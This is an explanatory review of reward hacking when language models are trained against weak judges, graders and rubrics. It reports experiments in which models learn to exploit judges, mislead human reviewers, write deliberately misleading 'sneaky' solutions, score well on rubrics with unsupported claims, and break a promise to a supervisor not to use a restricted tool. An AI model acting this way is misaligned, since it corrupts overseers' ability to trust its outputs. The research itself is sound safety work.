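In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of flawed ones, except that it accepts every answer written in one unusual style. At first the model uses that style for 2% of its answers, and only 25% of those are correct, compared with 60% of its ordinary answers. Ordinary answers pass 58% of the time and answers in the unusual style always pass, so training makes the style more common. The table shows what happens if the style's share rises to 90% and nothing else changes.

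| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| Flawed answers the judge accepts | 13.3% | 95.0% |
| Verdicts that are right | 88.7% | 31.5% |

The judge follows the same rule in both columns. A developer who tested the judge on 100 answers before training would have seen about two in the unusual style and could easily have missed the problem. Without an answer key, the developer would see only the first row during training, and that row looks like success.

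### Errors with a pattern

A judge's mistake spreads like this only if the model can recognise or reproduce whatever causes it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes 814 training runs in which small language models answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

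One of the graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so its false passes had no pattern. After the model trained against it, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions. The model had memorised individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, but had not learned a way to get wrong answers accepted on new questions.

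False fails did spread when they shared a subject. At its normal setting, the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge stricter, until it accepted only 35%. It then required near certainty, and rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

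This strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On new questions, a Llama model trained with it refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states it had known, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, but still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

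To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand, using a grader about as lenient as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. The training set had 750 questions, so twelve verdicts hardly affect a judge's measured accuracy. The trained models' overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss either. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

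The judge's knowledge mattered much less than its uncertainty. Models rewarded using the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than an untrained model that answers each question 32 times and abstains when its answers disagree. Yue and Vance also rewarded a model for agreeing with the answer it gave most often before training, and this worked about as well as using the answer key. An overseer that doesn't know the answers can therefore teach a model when to abstain, at least on short factual questions where the model's confidence is already a good guide to whether it is right.

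### When people supply the reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that training can make outputs harder for people to check. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, using rewards that imitated human reviewers' judgments. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run.

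After training, reviewers' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one reward model, reviewers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With another, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programs, the rate of false passes rose by 18.3 percentage points. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. A detection method that reads a network's internal activity did no better than chance here, although it had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted misbehaviour.

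The reviewers had little time and accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before training, so careful experts might have done better. More recent experiments have mostly used model judges, which let researchers follow the effect through a whole training run. These experiments show the same pattern in much more capable models.

### A judge alone and a judge with a critic

The most detailed of these experiments also tested whether debate helps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training solved slightly fewer than the judge at first but soon solved more.

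The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes for "correct". In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes for "incorrect". Kenton and colleagues used the right answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run where they used them to set the reward.

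| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

With the judge alone, the model learned to write what the judge would approve instead of solving the problem. One form of manipulation appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less and less informative about which answers were right. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer.

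The critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, but that is only two percentage points. The steadier accuracy with the critic matters more, because nobody can see when accuracy peaks on a task with no answer key, and a developer who relies on the judge alone will probably train past the peak without knowing it. The evidence comes from only three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The statistical test also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

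Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. A critic that learns along with the solver is not fixed. In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than using the judge alone. However, Kenton and colleagues cite another experiment in which a critic helped but optimising it added little. That experiment imitated training by picking the best of several attempts.

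When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit the comparisons even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critique improved accuracy to nearly what the normal judge had achieved with one critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, as in most of the debates without training.

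### Why critiques needed a word limit

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed. A judge that rejects everything gives correct and incorrect solutions the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

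Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions was not an adequate substitute for the limits. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept an unfair critic because the developer discards it after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable as long as the solver keeps improving. But they found that the critic often relied on emphasis and exaggeration, and they worry that limiting the length of its arguments may hide real flaws from the judge.

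Persuading the judge of the truth was also difficult. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained it with the true answers, but improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

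Another debate-training experiment from 2026 had a more mixed result. It used Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the levels reached with the judge alone and with true answers. But in a four-turn debate, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions after about 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. A judge as capable as the debaters also became less accurate, but more slowly.

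A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one.

The experimenters blamed the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, was never rewarded for honesty, and had the last word. Kenton and colleagues instead blame the starting model, which could already solve most of the problems. They think this led the experimenters to restrict the model's reasoning artificially, whereas their own model still had a lot to learn. The first explanation seems better supported, since Kenton and colleagues' critic had the same incentives and also overwhelmed the judge until they limited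 how much it could write. But the experiments used different models and problems, and the second experiment's reported results come from a single random seed, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

### Rubrics as rewards

Chen and colleagues argue that when rubrics supply the reward, separate criteria give a model more detailed feedback than a single score does. There is evidence that this helps. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study in which training on rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with training on overall ratings.

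The result depends on which judge applies the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics under each of five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about half the largest gain. The answers also became much longer. On a sample of questions, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 16% to 97% after training with the four judges measured. For one judge, adding a length penalty reversed most of this increase without lowering the score.

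Averaging the ratings of two judges gave a score of 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone (0.338). Leaving out the roughly 5% of outputs on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that a reward may be wrong, but it doesn't reveal errors that the judges share, such as the doubts about former capitals.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a grader's errors during training. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just started marking as met, and counted the grader as wrong on a criterion if three leading models all judged it unmet.

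| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column covers all criteria, while the second covers only new credits, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a grader that had wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten was wrong about most of the new credits by the end of training. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

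In 36% of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted something related but different. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. Splitting compound criteria into separate checks might therefore prevent many of these errors, whichever grader a developer uses.

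### When the rubric itself is the problem

A more accurate grader does not help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by about one point, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

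About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to accuracy and things it should avoid. Facts worth mentioning are easier to list than all the ways an answer might be wrong or misleading. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented this, and they trained only one model in each condition. HealthBench scores kept rising while overall quality fell, so a rubric-based benchmark can miss the problem too.

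Rubrics can also reward a confident answer to a question that the supplied documents cannot answer. Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. For 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric, this answer made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as an honest one.

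One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, and a model-written rubric treated this as grounds for a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be given scored 36.

The exact rates are uncertain, because the share of successful attacks on one set of 45 questions was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on how the researchers set up the model that checked for unsupported claims. The attacking model could also read the rubric, whereas a model in training usually has to discover by trial what earns reward. The experiment therefore shows how many rubrics can be exploited, but not how often training would exploit them. On these questions, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims,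 which suggests that the generated rubrics were at fault.

Some proposed remedies change how the criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer earns nothing for its content if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. As with the all-must-pass rule, a good answer can then lose its whole reward because of a single mistaken verdict, so the judge has to be especially accurate on the essential criteria.

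Developers can also watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the model's answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses a stronger model, to find credit that was given without any support in the answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a method that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the three leading models' scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising. Developers can use this method to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what the rubric leaves out.

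### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train the model to write solutions that a weak checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct.

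1. The verifier practised telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the provers' solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

In the helpful role, every correct solution received a higher reward than any incorrect one, so the prover could not gain by making a wrong answer persuasive. In the sneaky role, the prover wrote misleading solutions for the verifier to learn from.

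The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions, even though no human took part in the training. They became worse at checking the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions were hard for people to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two trained models a "legibility tax". The gap became smaller in later rounds.

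The game requires known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues left for future work the important question for oversight, which is whether a model trained this way will also write checkable solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows.

A later result suggests that a clear format is not enough. Kenton and colleagues had their solver write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. When the reward came only from the judge, accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, kept learning from solutions written to fool it, and the reward depended on whether the answer was correct as well as on the verifier's assessment.

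### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained against many graders may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit a reward out of habit, without any idea that a grader exists, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one by its behaviour.

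Højmark and colleagues distinguished reward-seeking from concern for the developers' wishes by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. A model motivated by its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, and a reward-seeking model should follow the grader. Using opposite beliefs also helps rule out the possibility that the documents just made one behaviour more familiar.

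They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
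| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on the grader than the early version's did. The late version was not simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while other authorities' influence changed little, though the size of the trend varied from task to task.

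Learning to exploit rewards may strengthen this tendency. In one coding-style test, the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points. For a version trained to reward hack, the shift was 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a much smaller change in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

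A weak judge is a particular problem with such a model, which will aim for what looks right to the judge even when it is wrong. Good results on safety tests are also less reassuring, because the model may recognise that someone is grading it. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders reward, without changing how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.
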